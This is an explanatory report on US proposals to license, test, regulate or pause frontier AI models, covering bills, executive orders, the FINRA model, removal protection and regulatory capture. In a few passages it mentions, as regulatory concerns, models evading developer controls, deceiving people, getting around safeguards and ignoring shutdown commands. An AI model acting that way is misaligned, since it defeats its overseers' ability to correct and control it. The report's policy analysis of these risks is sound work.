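Suppose the agency tries a substitute in which 20 volunteers without laboratory training attempt to produce a harmless virus with the model's help, while 20 others have only ordinary internet search. Three people in the first group succeed and one in the second. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in the model's favour would still appear by chance about 30% of the time. If the true success rates were 15% and 5%, testers would need roughly 140 volunteers in each group for a good chance of confirming the difference.

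Under a rule like the one for medicines, the company would have the burden of proof and would get no licence until it had better evidence. The Review Office would find this case harder. Its head, an under secretary of commerce, could prohibit release after finding "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, and would have 90 days to complete the review. The company could then ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit. The Secretary could set timelines by regulation, but the bill doesn't expressly require a company to hold back its model while the Office decides, so the model might already be on sale while an official was still considering the virus trial.

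The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing. The Energy Department would give the company a formal report on a model's risks, but the company could release the model whatever the report contained, as long as it had taken part in the programme and supplied the requested material. Companies that refused to cooperate would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, including possible licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

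In one of the designs that Anthropic's framework offers governments, the agency may intervene if a company has skipped a required report, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe. It can't act on its own reading of the trial, a limit the framework presents as a protection against arbitrary decisions. If the evaluator honestly called the result inconclusive, the agency would have little basis for intervening unless it could argue that the trial had been too short.

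Anthropic then drafted a bill, published by Politico on 16 October 2026, that set a much higher bar. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal judge who owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. Three successes among 20 volunteers would almost certainly not be enough evidence. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer,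 users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft was also weaker on evaluators. In June Anthropic had suggested exploring licences and public ratings for them, and assigning them to companies at random in important cases, but the draft let them certify themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the companies they assess could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the draft's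 wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Amodei's November plan came six weeks later and is considerably stricter. It would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety and security. If the company had to demonstrate those improvements, the uncertain result of the virus trial would count against it.

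| Text | Trigger | Tests | Decision standard | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review Office bill, 2024 | More than 10^26 operations; general-purpose, or built for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work | Company runs the Office's evaluation | Office may prohibit release over "insufficiently mitigated" risks | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |
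| Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Energy Department programme | No pass mark; company must take part before release | At least $1 million a day |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Company tests and an outside evaluator | Listed failures, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Fines that rise with global revenue; bans on further releases |
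| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Frontier developers | Evaluators who certify themselves | Court finds a foreseeable, imminent risk above the casualty or damage limit | Court order against release or use |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Companies at or near the frontier | Government or licensed testers | Safety and security must keep up with capability | Blocks on release and internal training |

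### Conditions, monitoring and revocation

An agency with doubts about a model could approve it with conditions. For example, it could let the company offer the public a version that filters out biology questions and give only vetted laboratories the full version. The agency would need evidence that the filters work and that the company knows who its customers are. If the evidence is thin, the agency could limit the first release to a small group of users. These conditions wouldn't work if the company published the weights, because users could then remove the filters and nobody could recall the copies. The agency would have to judge an open release on what the model can do without safeguards.

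After release, the agency needs to hear about failures promptly. Anthropic's framework would give companies 15 days to report critical incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that injures someone, and would require a general risk report every six months. The agency also needs to know when a model changes, because developers update models often, and a new tool or more computing time per answer can make the same weights more capable. The FDA faces a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI, and it lets manufacturers get certain future changes approved in advance. A frontier regulator could allow routine updates in the same way and require new tests for anything that makes the model materially more capable or weakens its safeguards.

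Approval can also limit lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims against its manufacturer. Amodei wants to avoid this for AI and argues that compliance with an AI law should not shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this argument approvingly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

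Revocation is easiest when the company runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off, but hospitals and software firms may already depend on the model. While it investigates, the agency could order the company to restore the previous version or block one kind of use. The Review Office bill has no clear procedure for such orders, because it ties the power to prohibit a model to a review before deployment. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

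Regulators sometimes act before they have a full explanation. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash and long before investigators finished their work. Other governments had already grounded it. But by then there had been two crashes with similar flight paths, and a regulator of frontier models would hope to act before the first serious accident.

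### What carries over from medicines, aircraft and reactors

A company that wants to sell a blood-pressure drug names the condition, the dose and the patients. Its trials have an endpoint, a result chosen beforehand, such as the fall in blood pressure after 12 weeks. The FDA can then weigh the benefit to those patients against the side effects. A general-purpose model has no defined use or dose. Its benefits and harms also fall on different people, such as a programmer who saves an hour and a person who dies in an attack carried out with the model's help, and no single trial measures both. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which is called off-label use, and nearly every use of a general-purpose model is off-label in this sense.

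The AI Now Institute still considers approval before sale worth borrowing, because it puts the burden on companies to check their products before the public uses them. The institute also warns of "check-box certification", in which a company completes the required forms and the regulator learns little about the danger. An agency can reduce this problem by choosing endpoints for particular harms. In the virus trial, the endpoint is whether each volunteer produces the virus. The trial can support a decision only about biological risk.

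Amodei prefers the comparison with cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. Aviation has a more exact safety standard than AI. The FAA requires a failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers show that a design meets this standard by combining the failure rates of separate parts, because testing it directly would take billions of flight hours. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Two safety filters trained on similar data may also miss the same attack, so multiplying their error rates could understate the risk.

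Late in the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power to push the plane's nose down, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI agency that tests a checkpoint in March and approves the finished model in June could also miss a late change unless it tests the final version, with the tools that customers will get.

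Nuclear regulation is the closest model for a training licence, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve a reactor before anyone builds it. Under the NRC's older procedure, a company needs a permit to build a plant and then a licence to operate it. The NRC also stations inspectors at the plants. But its engineers can calculate from a reactor's drawings how the core would heat up if a pump failed, and nobody can make an equivalent calculation from a training plan. Nuclear projects also move at a different pace. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for two new reactors in 2008, received its licence in 2012 and began commercial operation of the first in 2023.

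Amodei allows that powerful AI may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, and that governments would then need stronger measures. Governments control who may possess such materials, so treating AI the same way would mean licensing access to the weights as well as the sale of the product.

### Objections to licensing

Free-market critics expect licensing to protect large companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, and his co-author Neil Chilson call an "FDA for algorithms" a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation", in a passage the AI Now Institute quotes. Unlike a small developer, a large one can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over many products. Altman asked for licensing while running one of the largest developers, which did not ease the critics' suspicion.

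The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. The example run costs $139 million in chip rental, so a company that can afford it can probably afford an application. Anthropic's framework adds its tests of revenue and research spending for the same purpose. The FRONTIER Act uses tiers. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, every frontier developer would publish reports, large ones would need a third party to certify that they follow their chosen safety framework, and only very large ones would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. But under Anthropic's test, a new company with little revenue could spend $900 million a year on research and stay outside the rules, however dangerous its model.

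A stronger objection is that licensing causes delay. Amodei himself complains that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European systems. Trials take up most of that time, and the FDA aims to review a standard application in about ten months. Even the Review Office's 90 days would be three times as long as the example run, and people who could use a better model for medical research would have to wait. An agency can shorten the wait by testing during training and reserving full reviews for models clearly more capable than those it has already approved. A fixed deadline helps companies plan, but if approval is automatic when the deadline passes, an agency with too few staff will approve models it hasn't examined.

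Critics also point out that no accepted safety test exists, and Anthropic concedes that the field of independent evaluators is not yet mature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's own proposals for federal rules, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, described the override of state laws in far more detail than the methods of measurement. It also found that most of what would make the system work "has yet to be built".

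Drug regulation offers a partial precedent for requiring approval before testing standards are settled. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that drugs work, but the FDA did not set out in detail what counts as an "adequate and well-controlled" study until 1970. The legal requirement gave companies a reason to develop better trials. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill similarly puts testing first and permanent standards later. This approach suits risks that show up in small trials, but it is less convincing for loss of control, because there may be no safe way to simulate the event the agency wants to prevent.

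Finally, Thierer and others argue that existing agencies and courts can deal with AI. The FDA already reviews medical devices that contain it, and car-safety regulators can order recalls. AI Now, which generally wants tougher regulation, also worries that a new approval system could draw attention away from enforcing current law. The argument is a good one for most products, because these agencies know their industries. But, like the FTC, they have little power over a model that is still in training. The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and its scientists can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build one. Without a statute such as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, though, they can't compel a company to let them test its model.

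## Who runs the regulator: independence, funding, expertise and capture

An agency with the legal power to test or block AI models may still use that power badly. Its leaders may fear dismissal by the president, or depend on the companies they oversee for money and staff. How well the agency works therefore depends largely on who appoints and removes its heads, who funds it, who employs the technical experts and who can overrule its decisions.

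American proposals use four institutional forms. A commission, such as the FTC, has several members who vote. An office inside a department answers to the officials above it. A cabinet department, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose for AI, has a single secretary at its head. A self-regulatory organisation is funded by industry and makes and enforces rules under a government supervisor.

| Form | Who appoints and removes the heads | Who pays | Who has the technical staff | Who can overrule a decision |
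|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | President appoints with Senate consent and, since June 2026, can probably remove at will | Congress, sometimes through fees | The commission, usually on federal pay | Courts; the president can replace members |
| Office in a department | Department or White House | Congress, through the department's budget | The office, with help from other agencies | Every official above it |
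| Cabinet department | President appoints with Senate consent and removes at will | Congress | The department, including any offices Congress moves into it | President and courts |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Depends on its charter; FINRA's board mixes public and industry members | Member companies | The organisation, free of federal pay scales | Supervising agency, then courts |

A cabinet secretary can decide quickly and has direct access to the president, but the president can dismiss a secretary at any time. Until 2026, commissioners' protection from dismissal was the main reason to prefer a commission.

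### Removal protection, from Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner whose views differed from his own. The FTC Act allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had alleged none of these. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

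The Supreme Court ruled for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Nine years earlier, it had held in a case about a postmaster that presidents could remove executive officials without the Senate's consent. The justices treated the FTC differently because they considered its work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning closer to making laws and deciding cases than to carrying out the president's policies. Congress gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of other agencies.

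Later justices doubted that description of the FTC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court said in 1988 that the modern agency would count as executive "at least to some degree". From 2010 the Court repeatedly narrowed the exception but did not abolish it.

President Trump fired the FTC commissioners Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya in March 2025. The reason given in their dismissal letters, quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, was that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement because *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding. The Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case.

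On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove at will the officials who use it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies in federal court, and the majority considered all of these powers executive. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the founders disagreed about it.

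In *Trump v. Cook*, issued the same day, however, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow. A new AI agency would have no comparable history.

### What Congress could still give a new commission

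Congress can still create an AI regulator "like the FTC", with five members, fixed terms and the same investigative powers, but it probably can't stop a president from firing the members over a decision. The majority said an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, and licensing training runs or fining developers would fit that description. A commissioner who wanted to block a model that the president favoured would know that doing so risked dismissal.

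The Congressional Research Service lists some procedural protections that Congress could still adopt. Congress could require a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present before the agency acts. It could also require a supermajority, so that a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other party would need at least one minority vote to act.

Either rule can leave an agency unable to act. The National Labor Relations Board needs three members to decide cases, and it lacked them for most of 2025 after Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox. If an AI agency lost its quorum, no new training run could start under a law that required a licence, while every run could go ahead under a law that let companies start unless the agency objected.

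The ruling also allows independent bodies with less power. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as allowing Congress to establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Congress could probably set up its own body to test models and publish the results, much as the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes, but that body couldn't block a release.

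Another option, which Anthropic's draft bill takes, is to leave the final decision to federal judges, whom a president cannot fire. But the Commerce Department would still choose whether to bring a case, and the president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce.

Independent funding offers limited protection too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than annual appropriations, but in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request the next instalment.

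### An office without authority: the Commerce Department's testing center

The United States already has a government office that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department.

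Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits the center with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who led model alignment work at OpenAI. But the center's funding this year is about $15 million, counting part of a loan, enough to rent the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example for three days. A CNN report carried by KEYT puts its staff at about 30. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding.

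In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also acting as the center's director.

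Officials have also changed whom the staff answer to. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior staff members would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Critics told ABC News that political officials might alter or suppress CAISI's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Their argument has some force, because CAISI had little influence in its previous position. It had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models days before the government restricted both in June, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision.

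In Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. An earlier draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would move the center out of NIST and authorise $100 million, which is still less than the cost of renting chips for the example run. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. Writing the center into law would make it harder to abolish, but wouldn't oblige anyone to follow its advice.

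### How FINRA works under the SEC

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by member fees, that writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals and resolves disputes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA.

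With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public must join FINRA. To adopt a new rule, FINRA files a draft with the SEC, which invites comments and can reject it. FINRA's examiners can demand records from any member, and a firm that refuses may lose its membership and with it most of its business. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel a firm for breaking the rules. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

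This arrangement funds a specialist regulator without taxpayers' money, and FINRA can pay its staff more than the government could. But it depends on compulsory membership, because examiners would have much less power over brokers who could leave after an unfavourable inspection.

FINRA also depends on the SEC for legal authority. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body would face the same problem if it tried to bar a model from the market on its own authority.

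*Slaughter* has also weakened the independence of FINRA's supervisor, the SEC. The president can't directly fire FINRA's governors, but SEC commissioners, who can reject FINRA's rules and reverse its penalties, now probably serve at the president's pleasure. Calling an AI body "private" wouldn't necessarily protect its leaders either. Congress gave that label to the accounting-oversight board it created in 2002, but the SEC appoints the board's members, and the Supreme Court treated them as government officers in 2010.

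### The June 2026 executive order

The FINRA proposals for AI followed a confused attempt at voluntary review. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It directs officials to develop a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A model with modest hacking skills would apparently fall outside the definition even if it could guide an amateur through growing a virus.

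Under the executive order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a May draft allowed 90 days and some in industry wanted 14. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

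That same month, however, the government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate those users from everyone else, so it switched off both models. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 and made significant changes at the government's request. The review had been voluntary, but the government had shown that it could restrict a model by other means.

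CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the detailed framework for voluntary review in August but had not published it in September. Developers outside the small group that had seen it couldn't know what the government expected of them.

### Hassabis's standards body and the White House plan

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Hassabis is the chief executive of Google DeepMind, which develops Google's frontier models. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He doesn't say who would appoint these members.

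The body would identify frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of tests instead of by training compute. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would need to pass them before offering any frontier model in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

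Examiners would look for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Companies would help write the early tests, but the body would later develop its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them. The review would normally begin shortly before release, after the company had finished training the model and perhaps used it internally for months. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

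Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's, under which a federal agency could block releases from the start. Hassabis's plan could begin without waiting for Congress, but companies could ignore unwelcome results until it became compulsory.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg article published in Claims Journal. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg could not establish who would fund the regulator, what it would test or how the SEC would oversee AI companies. The SEC is a slightly odd choice, since its staff are experts in securities, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately held.

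According to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end". In late September Trump ruled out making Bessent his "AI czar" and promised an AI adviser and a new AI force instead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). By early December neither Hassabis's proposal nor Bessent's plan appeared to have produced an institution.

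Four days later Trump and six companies announced their voluntary accord. "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies have since agreed to appoint internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They negotiated these dates with the government's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence. The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits.

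In the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions of governance open. Unlike FINRA, the accord has no compulsory membership, no common rulebook and no supervisor that can penalise a company for breaking its commitments.

### How a regulator could come to depend on the companies

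Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, admitted no new major carriers between 1938 and 1978. An AI regulator could be captured without bribery if it came to depend on developers for money, then for staff, then for access to their models.

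Testing frontier models is expensive. If six developers split a regulator's $300 million budget equally, losing one would cut the budget by $50 million, or a sixth. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them matter as much to its finances.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), compare industry funding of this kind with the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. The September accord has the same weakness, because each AI company hires its own auditor.

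FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having more public than industry governors on its board. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that shift the board's priorities. They propose dividing the funding instead, so that industry could pay for shared testing equipment but only neutral funders would pay for defining what counts as "safe". Independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organisation that can handle classified material, could work alongside a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

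The regulator would also need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the developers. A former employee may know where a company's tests are weak but still own its shares, and an examiner who hopes to be hired by a company may hesitate to criticise it. Federal ethics law bars government officials from decisions that affect their own finances, but a private standards body would have to write its own equivalent rules. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession with stable careers, and suggest scholarships that students repay through public service.

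Even a well-paid examiner can do little without access to the model. Companies currently grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry about being denied access to the next release. Nguyen and colleagues propose combining access and funding in multi-year agreements that cover both internal and public models, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw its access or funding. A statute could go further and require companies to provide both, with the fee set by a formula.

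A regulator that relies on a few companies in all these ways may gradually adopt their view of which risks matter and what precautions are affordable. It may overlook dangerous practices that the large developers share, or set requirements that only they can meet. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, sees signs of the second problem in the unpublished White House framework, which the large companies had read but most open-source developers had not. This is good evidence of unequal access, but it doesn't show that officials weakened any safety requirement to benefit the companies.

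### Political retaliation

A regulator can also be too obedient to politicians. If a vague standard lets it delay a product worth billions of dollars, and the president can fire its leaders, an administration could use it to punish a company for its politics or for what its chatbot tells users. Every company would then have a reason to seek the president's favour.

The restrictions on Anthropic are the main example. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the government created a "licensing system in disguise", worse than formal licensing because companies didn't know the standard and had no proper way to appeal. Anthropic believed officials had already accepted the model's safety after testing. The government then cited verbal evidence of a jailbreak that another company had reported, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted.

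Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had been open about his disdain for the company, which gave grounds for suspecting hostility. But the government also delayed OpenAI's model, and officials had reason to worry about software that could find and exploit security flaws. They published no technical justification, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had acted from caution or spite.

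Londoño wants Congress to define the risks that justify intervention and the measures officials may use. The government would have to publish its reasons, and companies and scientists could challenge them. These rules would help against capture, since a regulator that had secretly favoured a company would have to defend its decision in public. They wouldn't prevent a president from replacing the regulator's leaders, but they would give a court or a congressional committee a record to examine.

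A regulator will find it harder to publish the reasons for its decisions when the evidence could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: an unclassified rating for the public, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous capabilities for cleared officials. They want these levels settled before the first classified finding, because officials tend to extend secrecy when its limits are undefined. The regulator would also need strong security, because its early access to every leading developer's models would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for foreign spies.

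## How a moratorium is written: what stops, for whom, for how long

A moratorium stops every project above a set threshold, so officials have less room to favour one company over another than they do under licensing. But its drafters have to settle in advance what a regulator could decide case by case: the activity that stops, the trigger (the size or capability at which the rule begins to apply), any exemptions, the length, the condition for lifting the halt and the penalty. Few of the texts published since 2023 contain all six clauses.

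### Two open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 1,000 people soon signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. The labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules.

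This trigger was easy to understand but hard to apply. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A lab also couldn't be sure before training a model whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4, and the model might turn out better at coding but worse at translation.

No leading lab announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company kept improving GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. By March 2024 Google and Anthropic had both released models that rivalled GPT-4. President Biden chose disclosure over a moratorium. His October 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

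Several companies have promised to stop under conditions they set themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" of systems they could not operate safely. Each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met. Sanders complained that none of them had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises, and presented his bill as a way to hold the companies to them.

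In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets a condition for ending the halt, but it doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or the public has consented. It would also let companies keep training stronger models until the models approached superintelligence, and the companies might not recognise that point before passing it.

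### Halting construction

In March 2026 Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which targets data centers instead of training runs. It would prohibit companies from starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data center. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put forward the House version, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

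A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each. This second test applies whatever the computers are used for, so it could cover a large weather-forecasting center. Twenty megawatts would supply about 13,000 H100s, which would take about seven months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

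The halt has no fixed length and ends only when Congress has passed laws that meet a long list of conditions and expressly terminated the moratorium. Under those laws, the government would have to approve AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and would need union labor and the consent of affected communities. Congress could agree on safety testing and still leave the moratorium in place because members disagreed about union labor.

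To discourage companies from building abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. The ban would begin the day the bill became law. Few if any countries would have such laws by then, so the ban would stop almost all of these exports.

The bill has no fines or prison terms. The Secretary of Energy could demand records, inspect sites and refuse future permits to companies that disobeyed. The department would also publish quarterly reports on each data center's water use, noise, emissions, wages and other local effects, but the reports wouldn't have to include the number of chips or what they are computing. Officials could therefore confirm that a data center had stopped growing without learning anything about the models trained there. The 100,000-chip cluster could still finish a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP every year.

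### Calls from inside the industry

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would let governments slow development later, and the employees did not ask for an immediate halt.

Amodei's September essay went further, calling for slower gains in capability, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed it. The executives' support for an actual pause has been conditional. The data center bill's findings cite Hassabis as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also stopped, and quote Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Most of the bills have conditions that delay the end of a pause, but the executives' conditions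 delay its start, and would prevent it if every company and country waited for proof that the others had stopped.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 combines a pause on advanced AI, which lasts until the new department has rules and a process for reviewing models, with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, define superintelligence in two ways:

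- A system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people in many different areas, or which somebody could easily modify to reach that level.
- A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The ban extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a shutdown command or launching unauthorised cyberattacks.

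People who violate or try to get around these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. These penalties are much harsher than the FTC's $53,088 a day, and a company couldn't treat them as a business expense. They also make exact definitions more important. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and an engineer could reasonably be unsure whether a model could "easily" be modified to match human abilities.

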